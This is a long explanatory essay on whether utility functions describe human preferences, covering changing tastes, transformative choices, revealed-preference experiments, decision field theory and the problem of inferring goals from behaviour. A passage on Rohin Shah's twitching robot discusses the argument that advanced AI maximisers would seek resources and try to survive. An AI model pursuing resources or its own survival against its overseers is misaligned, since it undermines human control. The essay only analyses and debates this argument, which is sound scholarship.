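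These predictions depend on a stock of capital that nobody can see, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the functions linking goods to what people make of them are very hard to determine. A modeller who can assume any hidden capital can explain any change in behaviour, just as he could by adding the date. Stigler and Becker accuse those who appeal to changing tastes of allowing themselves "endless degrees of freedom", but their own model is more constrained only if the capital depends on things we can measure, such as hours of listening or years of schooling. Callahan (2001), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, objects that if he liked chocolate ice cream last year and likes vanilla this year, he would ordinarily say that his tastes had changed. Stigler and Becker would have to find a difference in the prices he faces, his income or his experience to explain the switch.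 They admit that they can't explain everything, but defend the search for such differences as more productive than attributing the change to taste.

A more serious problem with applying the model to John is that Alex, unlike companionship, is not replaceable. If John wanted only companionship, he would leave Alex for anyone who could give him 11 units an hour, if the gain outweighed the losses from divorcing. Many married people would not. Or suppose that Alex falls ill and can recover only by moving far away for good, and that John will never hear whether the treatment worked. He would lose companionship by agreeing to the move, but if he loves Alex he may well agree. To predict that, we have to put Alex's welfare into his utility function. This makes the goal coupled again, because he would have given Alex's welfare no special weight if he had gone to college B.

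The model works better for fashion. Stigler and Becker suggest that people who follow fashions have a fixed taste for social distinction. People who start wearing something new gain distinction and reduce everyone else's, so the others have to catch up. Someone who wore a bustle for this reason would happily have exchanged it for whatever came next. We can therefore test whether a goal is only a means by offering the person a substitute and seeing whether they accept it. Only some of the goals that circumstances create would turn out to be means.

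### Comparing the two lives

If John would come to care about Alex or Beth for their own sake, a modeller could try to compare the two lives using the preferences he would have in each. Suppose each later John rates his own marriage 10 and the other 4. The apparent tie depends on the units of the two Johns' ratings, which are arbitrary, as they were for Nora's drinks in January and July. We can double or halve all of one John's numbers without changing any choice he would make.

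| | Life with Alex | Life with Beth |
|---|---|---|
| John at A | 10 | 4 |
| John at B | 4 | 10 |
| John at B, values doubled | 8 | 20 |
| John at B, values halved | 2 | 5 |

John at A rates his own life at 10. If we use the doubled values for John at B, he rates his at 20, and college B is better. If we use the halved values, college A is better. More data about John's choices at college B won't help, because all three versions fit those choices. Asking both Johns to rate their satisfaction from 0 to 10 doesn't help much either, because they may both answer 10 and we still wouldn't know whether they mean the same thing by it.

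The counterfactual reply, on which people rank whole histories, avoids this problem by asking only one person. Before John flips the coin, we describe both lives to him in full, including how he would come to feel about Alex or Beth, and ask which he would rather have. If he says he doesn't mind, the two lives have the same utility. We can also ask him about going to college A and marrying Beth, or going to B and marrying Alex, and he might rank both well below the other two. His answers put all four lives on a single scale, so a utility function can compare the colleges. Utility theory only requires John to have preferences between histories, including some in which he loves Alex, even if his present goals don't include Alex.

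However, the function represents John at eighteen. After ten years with Alex, he may say that he would much rather have had this life than the one with Beth. If he had gone to college B, he would say the opposite. Neither history has changed, and both descriptions already include how he would feel, but he now ranks the two further apart, and which one he ranks higher depends on which he has lived. This is the evidence against a stable ranking that the butter case lacked. A modeller can restore stability by including which college, if any, John has attended when he answers, but the function then has three possible rankings of the same two histories, one for John at eighteen and one for him after each college, and no single answer as to which history he prefers.

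Not everyone would change their mind like this. A man can be devoted to his wife and still believe that he would have been just as well off with someone else. If John's preferences between histories follow that belief, he is still indifferent at forty, and one function represents him throughout. So coupled goals don't always make the ranking of whole histories unstable, but they do when people come to prefer having lived the life in which they acquired those goals. The reversal has no effect on what John does at forty, since nobody can offer him the other marriage with its ten years of history. It matters more to anyone who decides which circumstances other people will live in, including a machine.

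John might also have no preference when we ask him at eighteen. "I don't mind" could mean that he finds the two lives equally good, or that he can't compare them. We can tell which by having college A offer him an extra $500. If he finds the lives equally good, the money should make him choose A. If he still wants to flip the coin, his preferences are incomplete, and no utility function represents them, because a function would have to give the two lives either the same number or different ones.

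The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes between gaps in a person's preferences by how they could close. Some can close in only one way, because the person has a ranking but hasn't worked it out yet. Others could close in several ways, and some can't close at all, because the person has no way to weigh the advantages of one option against those of the other. If John has a gap, it could probably close in more than one way, since ten years at college A would close it in favour of Alex and ten years at B in favour of Beth. In that case, if a modeller questions him more carefully at eighteen, the questioning helps to produce any answer he gives rather than uncovering a hidden one.

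### Utility that depends on the state

Economists face a similar problem with health insurance, because money may be worth more or less to people when they are ill. They use a state-dependent utility function, u(s, x), where s is the state of the world, such as being ill or well, and x is the prize. This is a contextual utility function in which the context is something the agent is uncertain about. The difficulty is separating the utilities from the agent's beliefs about which state will occur.

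Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi (2021), in *Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs, and Preferences*, derive such a function from conditional preferences. These are preferences between prizes on the supposition that the true state is one of a certain set. Their main axiom connects the sets. If someone prefers x to y given one set of states, and also given another set that doesn't overlap with it, then she must prefer x to y given that the state is in one set or the other. Suppose this holds, along with the usual axioms for lotteries, and that some prize is better than some other prize in every state. Suppose also that there are three states in which her preferences differ enough. Then there are a probability P and a function u such that, for any set of states E, she ranks prizes by

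Σ P(s | E) u(s, x),

where the sum runs over the states in E.

The theorem needs three states, but John's two colleges are enough to show what it leaves open. Suppose that before he goes to college, his aunt has to choose either a theatre subscription or a tent as a present for later in his life. With Alex he would come to love the theatre, and the subscription would be worth 10 and the tent 4. With Beth he would take up camping, and the values would be reversed. If each college is equally likely, both presents have an expected utility of 7. Now suppose John asks for the tent. He may think college B is twice as likely as A, which makes the subscription worth 6 and the tent 8. Or he may think the colleges are equally likely, but camping with Beth would matter to him twice as much. Doubling the values at B makes the subscription worth 9 and the tent 12, which is the same ratio as 6 to 8, and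 we can't tell from any choice between presents which explanation is right.

John knows the probability, because he will flip a fair coin. We can therefore rule out the first explanation and work out how large the unit is at college B compared with A. But we still can't work out which life is better, because he would still ask for the tent if we added 100 to everything at college B, just as Nora would have placed the same advance orders for breakfast.

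To get a unique function, Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi also assume that there are two prizes, one better than the other in every state, and that each is worth the same in every state. For John these might be a good job and a broken leg. If the job is exactly as good in a life with Alex as in a life with Beth, and the broken leg is exactly as bad, we can use these two points to set both scales, and this fixes the value of everything else. The assumption answers the critic only by denying his claim, because saying that a job is worth the same in both lives already compares the two lives. But the theorem does show how little comparison a modeller needs, since John doesn't have to weigh one marriage against the other if he can find two smaller things whose value doesn't depend on whom he marries.

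Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi allow a conditional preference to be read either as one the agent has now about a supposed case, or as one she would have after learning that the case was real. For health insurance the two will usually agree, but for John they can differ. At eighteen he may hate the idea of camping, even if he knows that he would love it by thirty. Asked what he now prefers on the supposition that he goes to college B, he could choose the theatre subscription, though he would choose the tent once he was there.

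### Choosing for someone who will want other things

Some defenders of utility theory see no problem in John's preferences changing, since he can have one utility function at eighteen and another at thirty. Each may predict what he does at that age quite well. But a student choosing a college is choosing for many later years, and he needs to know which of these functions to use.

He might not need to choose between them if all that changes is what he knows. Strohmaier and Messerli distinguish preferences that change because a person learns something from those that change fundamentally. Perhaps John has always wanted someone kind who shares his sense of humour, and at college A he learns that Alex is such a person. We could test this by telling him everything about Alex in advance. If he then wanted to marry Alex, only his information would have changed. If he said that Alex sounded nice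 but still left the choice to his coin, the years together must have given him more than information. Strohmaier and Messerli also count forming a preference where there was none as a preference change, but they point out that some formal models don't cover it.

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some experiences teach us things we could not learn in any other way, such as what a durian tastes like. Some also change what we care about most. Having a child may do both. If people are supposed to choose by imagining each outcome and asking how much they would value it, they can't properly choose whether to have a child, because they can't imagine what parenthood will be like for them. Asking parents may not solve the problem. Paul compares it to asking vampires whether to become a vampire. They all recommend it, but becoming vampires may have changed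 what they value. She suggests that people choose partly by whether they want to discover who they would become.

Richard Pettigrew, a philosopher who works on decision theory, replies that people can be uncertain about their own utilities just as they can about anything else. If John thinks there is an 80% chance that married life would be worth 10 to him and a 20% chance that it would be worth 2, its expected utility is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4. He can get these probabilities from people like him who have married, without having to imagine being married. This deals with his ignorance but not with the change in what he cares about. The 10 and the 2 must be on the same scale as his current utilities, but the people he asks are rating their marriages by the values they acquired in them.

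In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Pettigrew proposes a rule for combining those values. He treats a person at different times as a series of selves, a little like the members of a group, and recommends choosing by a weighted sum of the utilities of the past, present and future selves:

U(life) = α₁u₁(life) + α₂u₂(life) + …

Suppose that John, at eighteen, is told about both lives and rates life at college A at 8 and life at college B at 5. He would later rate his life at 10 if he went to A and at 12 if he went to B. If the eighteen-year-old's ratings have weight α and the later self's have weight 1 − α, college A has a value of 8α + 10(1 − α) = 10 − 2α, and college B has a value of 5α + 12(1 − α) = 12 − 7α. College A is better if α is more than 0.4. If α is less than 0.4, John should go to college B, even though he prefers A now, because his later ratings count for enough to outweigh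 that preference.

This rule gives definite advice where the critic said none was possible, but it works only if the selves' utilities are on the same scale. If we halved the utilities of John at B, the rule would recommend college A whatever the weights were. Rescaling every self's utilities so that its best outcome is worth 1 and its worst 0, a method Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi discuss for combining different people's preferences, may not solve this. Any self who thinks his own life is the best one possible would give it a 1, whether he is passionate about it or merely content. It would be better to set the scales using outcomes that matter equally to every self, if there are any.

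Another objection is that the rule rewards people for becoming easy to please. A third college might turn its students into people who want most of all to count blades of grass, and who rate this life at 20. Under the rule, John should go there unless his later self has a very low weight. He could give less weight to selves whose values are far from his own, but he might then reject changes he would be right to welcome, such as learning to care about his children.

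The same question arises with past selves. Strohmaier and Messerli mention a child who wants to be a firefighter but grows up to prefer tax accountancy. Few people would tell the accountant to retrain for the child's sake, although he might reasonably keep a promise he made to himself at twenty. The weights have to reflect distinctions like this, which aren't contained in each self's utility function.

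Someone has to choose the weights. If an adviser does, John may see no reason to accept them. John could choose them, but college could change which of his future preferences he wants to be guided by as easily as it changes his feelings about camping. If he sets the weights at eighteen, the sum helps him work out how he ranks the two histories at that age, and he may weight the same selves differently at thirty.

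## How well a utility function fits people in choice experiments

An experiment lasts an hour or two, so people's tastes have less time to change than they do over years of college, and a single utility function is more likely to fit their choices. Economists can test whether one fits without knowing what the function is.

### Contradictions between budgets

Their method, revealed preference, is to infer what a person prefers from what she bought and what else she could have afforded. Suppose Nora spends £10 a week on fruit. In the first week apples cost 50p and pears cost £1, and she buys 4 apples and 8 pears. In the second week the prices are swapped, and she buys 10 apples.

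| | Cost in week 1 | Cost in week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 apples and 8 pears | £10 (bought) | £8 |
| 10 apples | £5 (not bought) | £10 (bought) |

In week 1 Nora could have bought the 10 apples for £5 and spent the other £5 on more fruit, but she chose the mixed bag. If she always prefers more fruit to less, she must prefer the mixed bag to the 10 apples. In week 2 she could have bought the mixed bag for £8, so by the same reasoning she must prefer the 10 apples. No utility function that rises with the amount of fruit fits both weeks. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that if a person's purchases contain no contradictions of this kind, including longer cycles, some continuous utility function that rises with the quantity of every good fits all of them.

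Most shoppers contradict themselves at least once, so economists also measure how serious the contradictions are. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (2024), a survey of the field, describes Afriat's critical cost-efficiency index as arguably the most common measure. To calculate it, we shrink every budget by the same proportion until the contradictions disappear. If we cut Nora's budgets to £9, she could still have afforded the mixed bag in week 2, so the contradiction remains. It disappears once the budgets fall just below £8, so her index is 0.8. Someone with no contradictions scores 1.

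Nora's purchases scale up an example from Echenique (2021), *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*. Researchers often interpret a score of 0.8 to mean that the person wasted 20% of their income, and Echenique uses the example to question this. If Nora had bought each bag in the week when it was cheaper, she would have spent £13 instead of £20, a saving of 35%.

He also shows that the index is a poor measure of how stable someone's preferences are. He imagines two shoppers, Alice and Bob, who have the same two sets of tastes. Under one set, they spend 90% of their budget on the first good, and under the other, they spend 90% on the second. Alice follows one set in nine periods out of ten, while Bob switches every period. Both score 0.8, because the index depends on how bad the worst contradiction is and not on how many there are. A high score therefore means that a stable function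 comes close to fitting someone's purchases, but it doesn't show how often their tastes change.

### The same people in two settings

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, applied this test twice to 1,055 customers of a supermarket chain in southern China. They first used two years of purchase records to calculate how much meat and vegetables each customer bought each month, and at what average price. The same customers also took part in an experiment with 22 rounds. In each round, they divided 100 tokens between two accounts with different exchange rates, knowing that only one account would pay out and that each had a 50% chance.

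The average consistency index was 0.941 in the experiment and 0.946 in the supermarket. Chance can't explain scores this high. When Chen and colleagues simulated people who divided their tokens at random, only 1.5% scored above 0.9. But the two scores were uncorrelated, so customers who were consistent with tokens were no more likely to be consistent with groceries. We therefore can't assume that a utility function that fits someone's choices in a laboratory will fit her choices elsewhere equally well.

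Chen and colleagues then used a harder test. They kept each customer's budgets but shuffled the proportions in which she had divided them, and recalculated the index up to 10,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffled versions scored higher than her real choices, they counted her as an approximate utility maximiser. In the experiment, 77% of customers passed, but only 23% passed on their supermarket purchases. Some of this gap may come from the method, because shuffling barely changes the score of a customer who spends nearly the same proportion on meat every month. The supermarket budgets are also reconstructions from monthly averages, and no customer faced them in the shop.

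Context could explain some of the inconsistency, so Chen and colleagues compared purchases made around mealtimes with those made at other times. Combining the two groups lowered the index by 0.035, while combining two random groups of the same sizes lowered it by 0.030. The difference is statistically significant, but the time of day accounts for only about 0.005 of the index. They found similarly small effects for discounts and for spring compared with autumn or winter, and no significant difference between working days and days off. In spring, customers shifted from meat towards vegetables. A modeller who included the season could use this shift to predict next spring's shopping, but the other inconsistencies would remain.

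### Practice

People might also contradict themselves because they haven't yet worked out what they want. Dohmen and Gerasimou's *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility* (2024, since retitled *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis*) tested this by asking people the same questions repeatedly. The 308 subjects, in Britain and Germany, chose from 15 menus of two to four lotteries, with prizes of up to 24 pounds or euros. They saw each menu five times and got no feedback. They could postpone any choice, but lost half a pound or half a euro if that menu later determined their payment.

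Someone who picks one lottery on Monday and another on Tuesday may like them equally. Dohmen and Gerasimou therefore counted such switches as indifference and checked whether the indifference fitted the person's other choices. On this basis, 80 people, or 26%, followed a complete and transitive ranking perfectly through all 75 decisions. Forty-six of them qualified only because indifference was allowed. Of the 80, 53 were also expected utility maximisers (Dohmen and Gerasimou give the share as 65%). The others weren't necessarily far from consistent, since changing the answers to about two of the 15 menus would have been enough, on average across all subjects, to produce a consistent ranking.

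Dohmen and Gerasimou also tested the independence axiom. One menu offered two lotteries that each paid £12 on average, and another offered the same lotteries with the probability of each prize halved, as if the subject first had to win a coin toss. Over the whole experiment, 37% of subjects broke the axiom by choosing differently from the two menus.

Repetition made people faster and more consistent:

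| | First 15 decisions | Last 15 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent with a ranking without ties | 34% | 57.5% |
| Consistent with expected utility, without ties | 24% | 40% |
| Violated transitivity | 25% | 12% |
| Violated independence | 32% | 25% |
| Postponed at least one choice | 16% | 15% |
| Average time per decision | 20.7 seconds | 8.1 seconds |

At the end of the experiment, Dohmen and Gerasimou returned to the two-lottery menus on which a subject's first and last choices differed. They asked which lottery the subject now preferred, without revealing which choice had come first. Subjects named the later choice in 71% of cases. A modeller predicting someone's next choice should therefore give more weight to the later answers. But the experiment doesn't show whether the subjects discovered preferences they already had or formed them by choosing.

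Practice didn't reduce postponement. One pair, which had awkward probabilities such as 62.5% and 17.5%, accounted for 192 postponements, and 20 people postponed that choice all five times. Dohmen and Gerasimou suggest that some of these people had incomplete preferences that more thought wouldn't complete. The prizes for that pair were also the lowest on average, so some people may have decided the choice wasn't worth the effort.

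### When the question changes the answer

People's preferences can reverse depending on how they are asked about them. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic (1971) asked people to choose between a bet with a good chance of a small prize and a bet with a small chance of a large one, and later asked how much each bet was worth. For example, one bet might offer a 99% chance of winning $4 and the other a 33% chance of winning $16, with small losses otherwise that make the two worth about the same on average. Of 173 people, 127 put a higher price on the bet with the larger prize whenever they had chosen the safer one.

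If these people prefer more money to less, no utility function of the bets fits both their choices and their prices. Lichtenstein and Slovic explain this by proposing that people set a price by starting from the size of the prize and don't adjust enough for the chance of losing. A contextual utility function that gives the prize more weight when people set prices than when they choose predicts which way their preferences will reverse on new bets.

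Adding an option that nobody has a reason to choose can also affect how people choose between the others. Suppose a shop sells a plain beer for £2 and a better one for £4, then adds a third that is no better than the £4 beer but costs £4.50. More people may now choose the £4 beer over the £2 one. This is the attraction effect, which Huber and colleagues described in 1982. According to *Preferential attraction effects with visual stimuli* (2022), the effect at first seemed large and easy to replicate, but later research cast doubt on how widely it applies.

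*The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* (2025) describes the effect as robust when people choose by value but inconsistent when they judge what they see, with some experiments finding the reverse. *Perceptual Decoys Do Not Reliably Bias Choice* reports a test in which 50 people each made 400 judgements in a visual task earlier given to rhesus macaques. The experimenters predicted that an inferior option would bias the judgements, but they found no reliable effect. There is also less evidence from real purchases. Hoshino (2024) points out that shoppers spend their own money, may think more carefully than experimental subjects, and often don't see a product's qualities expressed as numbers. A modeller who included the extra beer in the context would still need to know whether it affects people in that shop.

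Attitudes to risk can also change with the context. Suppose Otto has £100 and can repeatedly toss a coin. In one game, heads adds £50 and tails takes away £40. In the other, heads adds 50% to what he has and tails takes away 40%. The first toss is the same gamble in both games, but after one head and one tail he has £110 in the first game and £90 in the second. If he wants his money to grow over many tosses, he should play the first game and refuse the second. A fixed utility function that depended only on his wealth after the next toss would imply the same choice in both.

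Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues, in *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk* (2026), had people gamble under both kinds of rule and estimated a separate utility function for each. The functions differed as maximising long-run growth would require. This is evidence against one fixed function over wealth, but it supports a simple account of how the function changes. If people try to make their wealth grow, we can predict which function should fit their choices under a new rule.

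### Sotala's objection and decision field theory

Kaj Sotala (2010), in *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful*, grants that a complex enough utility function could in principle model a person's preferences. But there are infinitely many ways to model them, so he asks which model is most useful and which makes the fewest misleading assumptions. He thinks utility functions are good for designing an artificial agent with stable preferences, but bad for describing beings without them.

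Sotala quotes three complaints that the philosopher Tim van Gelder (1995) made about utility theory. The theory doesn't explain the motivations that make an outcome valuable to someone at a given time. It treats utilities as static, so it can't explain well why they change or why preferences are inconsistent. And it leaves out deliberation, including people's hesitation and the relation between how long they think and what they choose. Stigler and Becker's hidden capital is an attempt to deal with the second complaint. The third applies to the lottery experiment, because a utility function that fits someone's last 15 choices doesn't explain why she made them in less than half the time.

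As an alternative, Sotala describes decision field theory, which the psychologists Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend published in 1993. He had come across it two days before writing about it and doesn't vouch for it. The theory starts from expected utility and adds a process of deliberation in several stages.

Suppose Nora is deciding between a picnic and a museum. The picnic is worth 8 to her in the sun and 0 in the rain, and the museum is worth 3 in the sun and 5 in the rain. With a 60% chance of sun, the picnic has an expected utility of 4.8 and the museum 3.8, so an expected utility maximiser would always choose the picnic. In decision field theory, Nora thinks about one kind of weather at a time, say sun 60% of the time and rain 40%. An option's value to her at that moment is called its valence. The picnic is ahead by 5 when she thinks about sun, and the museum is ahead by 5 when she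 thinks about rain. She keeps a running total of the picnic's lead, and chooses the picnic if the total reaches, say, 10 or the museum if it reaches −10.

| Step | Saturday's thought | Total | Sunday's thought | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sun | 5 | Rain | −5 |
| 2 | Rain | 0 | Sun | 0 |
| 3 | Sun | 5 | Rain | −5 |
| 4 | Sun | 10, picnic | Rain | −10, museum |

The forecast and her utilities are the same on both days, but she chooses differently because her attention moves differently. With this threshold, she would choose the picnic about 69% of the time and need about four steps on average. If the decision mattered more and she raised the threshold to 20, she would choose it about 84% of the time but need about 13 steps. The theory therefore links what she chooses to how long she takes.

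Past experience can give one option a head start. If Nora enjoyed the museum last week and starts at −5, she chooses the picnic only 42% of the time with a threshold of 10, but 73% of the time with a threshold of 20. The theory therefore predicts that people in a hurry will stick to what they did before more often than people who have time to think. In later stages of the theory, early or recent thoughts can count for more, and people pay more attention to consequences as they get closer to committing. Attention usually rises more steeply for bad consequences than for good ones, so someone who was happy to accept a job when signing was a month away might lose her nerve on the day.

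A head start could also explain some of what Dohmen and Gerasimou found. If people remember what they chose from a menu, they should choose it again, and faster. Memory wouldn't explain why their choices from different menus also became more consistent with one another, since someone whose choices form a cycle could remember and repeat them all.

Decision field theory still uses a utility function. If Nora's attention stopped fluctuating and she weighed both kinds of weather by their probabilities, she would be an ordinary expected utility maximiser. Even in the full theory, the picnic in the sun is always worth 8, however little she thinks about it. Sotala points out that this is unrealistic, because people don't always value an outcome the same amount when they end up in it. Although the theory can explain why Nora hesitates over a picnic, it can't explain how John comes to love Alex. It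 also requires more measurements, including her threshold, her starting point and how her attention moves. These are worth making if we want to predict hesitation or the effect of a deadline, but may not be if we only want to know what she usually does at weekends.

### Predicting demand

One commenter on Sotala's essay defends utility functions on the grounds that a model should predict better than its rivals. Simple economic models, he argues, predict that people buy less of something when its price rises and that rent control causes housing shortages. Decision field theory seems to him to have been tested on artificial laboratory tasks, and he doubts that it could predict as well outside the laboratory. Another commenter calls the prediction about prices trivial. Sotala accepts that a utility function can be a useful simplification in some situations, as long as people remember that it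 is a simplification.

The prediction about prices is useful but weak evidence that individuals maximise utility. The economist Gary Becker pointed out in 1962 that even people who choose at random will on average buy less of something when its price rises, because their money buys less. Suppose 1,000 people each have £10 and spend a random proportion of it on apples, with an average of half. They buy about 10,000 apples at 50p each, but only about 5,000 at £1, even though none of them has any preference between apples and anything else.

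A group can also be easier to predict than its members. If 1,000 people had Nora's utilities and the lower threshold, we couldn't say which of them would go on a picnic on Saturday, but we could expect about 690 to go. If the chance of sun rose to 70% and their attention shifted to match, we could expect about 845. An economist who wants to know how the weather or a change in price will affect the number of picnics can often ignore the hesitation that Sotala wants to explain, but someone advising Nora can't, because her choice on a given morning may depend on what she happened to think about first.

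This averaging works only if people's departures from the model are independent. When a shop adds the £4.50 beer, all its customers see it, and if the attraction effect occurs there, it pushes them all towards the £4 one. Averaging over more customers won't cancel that shift, so a forecast of the shop's sales has to account for what else is on the shelf.

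## The twitching robot and the claim that all behaviour maximises utility

Economists can find contradictions in shoppers' choices because they limit the utility function to particular variables, such as quantities of meat and vegetables. If the function may depend on everything that happens, including the agent's own actions, any behaviour maximises some utility function. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah makes this point in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* with the example of a robot that constantly twitches.

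### A function for every policy

Suppose the robot can twitch left (L) or right (R), and does so three times. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible histories. Its policy is to twitch left, then right, then left. We give that history a utility of 1 and the others 0:

| History | LLL | LLR | LRL | LRR | RLL | RLR | RRL | RRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

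The robot produces the only history with a utility of 1, so it maximises this function. Shah's own version assigns utility at each step. U(h, a) is 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise. Our robot then gets a total utility of 3, and any other sequence of twitches gets less.

The same trick works if the robot reacts to its surroundings, for example to a light that shows red or green before each twitch. There are 2 possible sequences of colours by the first twitch, 4 by the second and 8 by the third, so a policy has 14 entries, and there are 2¹⁴ = 16,384 policies. There are 64 histories, and for each policy we give a 1 to the eight it can produce, one for each sequence of colours. Under some of these policies, the robot seems to have wildly shifting goals. It might go towards the red light at first, avoid it a moment later, and then follow a page of random numbers,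 but it still maximises its function as well as any other robot does.

However, we need to know the whole policy before we can write the function down. If we have seen the robot twitch left and then right, the function that favours LRL and the function that favours LRR fit equally well, but they predict different final twitches. We can only choose between them after the third twitch, when there is nothing left to predict.

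Shah points out that most of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms are about lotteries, and we have only watched the robot take one history over others in a world without chance. In such a world the axioms require only a transitive ranking, and we can always get one by putting the history that happened at the top. The robot's behaviour therefore doesn't make the theorem empty, since the other axioms could still exclude some agents. To test those axioms we would have to offer the robot lotteries over histories, and it would twitch whatever we offered.

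Shah is responding to an argument about advanced AI, which says that an agent that violates the axioms follows one strategy when another would do better in at least one situation and worse in none. A very intelligent agent would notice and correct this, so we should expect it to look like an expected utility maximiser. The argument adds that such maximisers are dangerous, because agents with very different final goals would all seek resources and try to survive. Shah grants that the agent will look like a maximiser, but so does the twitching robot, which has no use for resources. He argues that the danger comes from having goals, which the axioms don't imply. Katja Grace replies that the axioms at least put pressure on an agent to acquire goals. Shah agrees that nobody would build an intelligent machine just to twitch, but he attributes this to the people who build machines rather than to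 the axioms.

He makes a similar point about mistakes. The worry that a powerful machine with a slightly wrong utility function would cause a catastrophe makes sense only for functions that represent high-level goals. If the function just assigns a one or a zero to each history, a slight error might be a one for a history in which Shah needlessly stubs his toe, which would be a minor harm.

### Mimicry and preference

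John's college determines whether he comes to love Alex or Beth. Shah's construction gives him a utility function too, by assigning a 1 to every life in which he does what he would do in the circumstances. The two colleges then tie, which matches what he said when he flipped the coin, but they tie only because he would act in character at either one. A life in which Alex dies after a year also gets a 1, as long as John grieves in character. So an agent with coupled goals does have a utility function, but this one includes nothing about what he wants.

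Two people argued about this in 2009 in the comments on a LessWrong post, *the utility curve of the human population*. One, whom the other calls Vladimir, is evidently Vladimir Nesov, and his opponent appears to be the user cousin_it. Nesov maintained that a program with a huge enough utility function could behave exactly like a human by maximising expected utility, but he called this claim "both trivial and useless". His opponent accepted the claim but wanted to "represent the data structure of preferences" rather than mimic behaviour.

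By this he meant a graph, in which the nodes are hypothetical situations and an arrow from one to another marks a preference. A real person's graph, he thought, has missing arrows and contains cycles, so turning it into a complete ranking means changing it somewhere, and he doubted that there was one correct way to do this. Maurice, who prefers home to Rome, Rome to mountaineering and mountaineering to home, shows the difficulty. We can break his cycle by reversing any one of the three preferences:

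- home, Rome, mountaineering
- Rome, mountaineering, home
- mountaineering, home, Rome

Each ranking keeps two of his three preferences, and each puts a different option first.

Nesov answered that some of the arrows are errors. When a person realises that he has made a mistake, he doesn't want anyone to treat the mistaken answer as correct by definition. In Nesov's view, a person's preferences are the correct answers to questions about whole histories, which are too large to ask or answer in practice. His opponent replied that "whims are all we can observe", and asked how we could separate the signal from the noise even in principle. He compared Nesov's view to believing in an ideal market price that real trading distorts. Nesov admitted that he had no method. I think Nesov was right that people make mistakes about what they want, but his opponent's question is harder than either of them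 made it sound.

### Putting the content back

One remedy is to restrict what the utility function depends on. Suppose the twitching robot moves along a numbered track, one square per twitch, and starts at square 0. Twitching left, right and left takes it to square −1. If utility depends only on the final square, we can still fit the robot's behaviour by making −1 the best square. But left-left-right and right-left-left also end there, so the function no longer explains why the robot took one route rather than another. The function also predicts that the robot would twitch left three times if we started it at square 2, but it twitches left, right and left as before and ends at square 1.

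Restricting utility functions to snapshots of the world leaves out agents that care about how they reached a given state. Shah sees no reason to assume that an AI system would have a utility function restricted in this way.

Another remedy leaves the function unrestricted but favours simple explanations. A simplicity prior gives each explanation a weight before we look at the evidence, and halves that weight for each extra bit in its description. An explanation ten bits longer than its rival therefore starts with about a thousandth of the weight. The choice of what has to be simple matters a lot. Suppose Nora drives to work by turning left at the church and right at the bank. We could explain this by a simple policy of making those two turns, or by a simple goal, getting to the office, together with her beliefs about the roads. If the road past the church closes and she hears about it, the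 policy implies that she will drive up to the barrier, while the goal implies that she will go another way. If she hasn't heard, both imply that she will turn left as usual. Since what the goal implies depends on what she believes, the prior has to cover her beliefs and goals together.

A simplicity prior sometimes favours a policy over a goal. "Never lie" is a very short policy, but a utility function over the outcomes of an honest man's conversations would be long, because telling the truth sometimes wins him a friend and sometimes loses him one. The prior always counts against Shah's construction, because the description of a function that rewards following a policy has to include the policy, which makes it slightly longer than the policy alone.

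A stricter remedy is to require that the agent contain the utility function and use it to choose its actions. Shah expects an agent that maximises an explicitly represented utility function to be goal-directed most of the time, because a function that somebody has written down must be fairly simple. We can also test for this from the outside. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) uses Kenton and colleagues' (2023) definition of an agent as a system that would change its policy if it knew that its decisions affected the world differently. Suppose we rewire a robot's motor so that the signal for left moves it right, and let the robot find this out. A robot whose goal is to reach the left end of the track will start sending the other signal, while the twitching robot will send the same signals as before.

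### A planner and its opposite

Even with such remedies, behaviour may not reveal what an agent wants if the agent makes mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a reward function R and a planner p. The reward function gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. The planner turns these rewards into a policy and contains all of the person's rationality and biases. An observer sees only the policy, p(R), and has to infer both p and R from it.

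Suppose Nora takes cocoa over water on a freezing afternoon. At least three pairs explain this:

| Reward for cocoa | Reward for water | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Take the drink with the highest reward |
| −1 | 0 | Take the drink with the lowest reward |
| 0 | 0 | Take cocoa, whatever the rewards |

The first explanation is that she likes cocoa and chooses well. The second is that she dislikes it and always picks what she likes least. The third is that she doesn't care and picks it out of habit. Watching her for longer won't tell us which is right, because we can extend all three to fit any choice she makes. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows exactly what an agent would do in every situation, and show that every reward function is still compatible with every policy, because some planner will always produce that policy from that reward function.

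Preferring the simplest explanation gives us little reason to reject the second one, even though it seems perverse. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the rewards. We can turn a program for the right pair into one for the opposite pair by putting a minus sign in front of the rewards and another in the planner, which reverses them again before using them. The second program is hardly longer than the first and has all the same quirks. If Nora takes the first drink on the list when she is tired, both programs include that habit, even though she dislikes everything she chooses in the second.

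Simplicity may even favour a wrong explanation. Given any planner and reward function that together explain Nora's behaviour, we can run the planner to get her policy, and then write "she wants to do exactly this, and does it". This adds only a few lines, so the resulting explanation is never much longer than the shortest one available. Its reward function is 1 for the action she takes and 0 for any other, as in Shah's construction. The right explanation is probably much longer, because it must also include which of her choices are mistakes. In one experiment, people changed how much they would pay for things after thinking about the last digits of their social security number, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Their policy already includes the prices they offered, but a correct explanation must also include how much of each price is due to the number.

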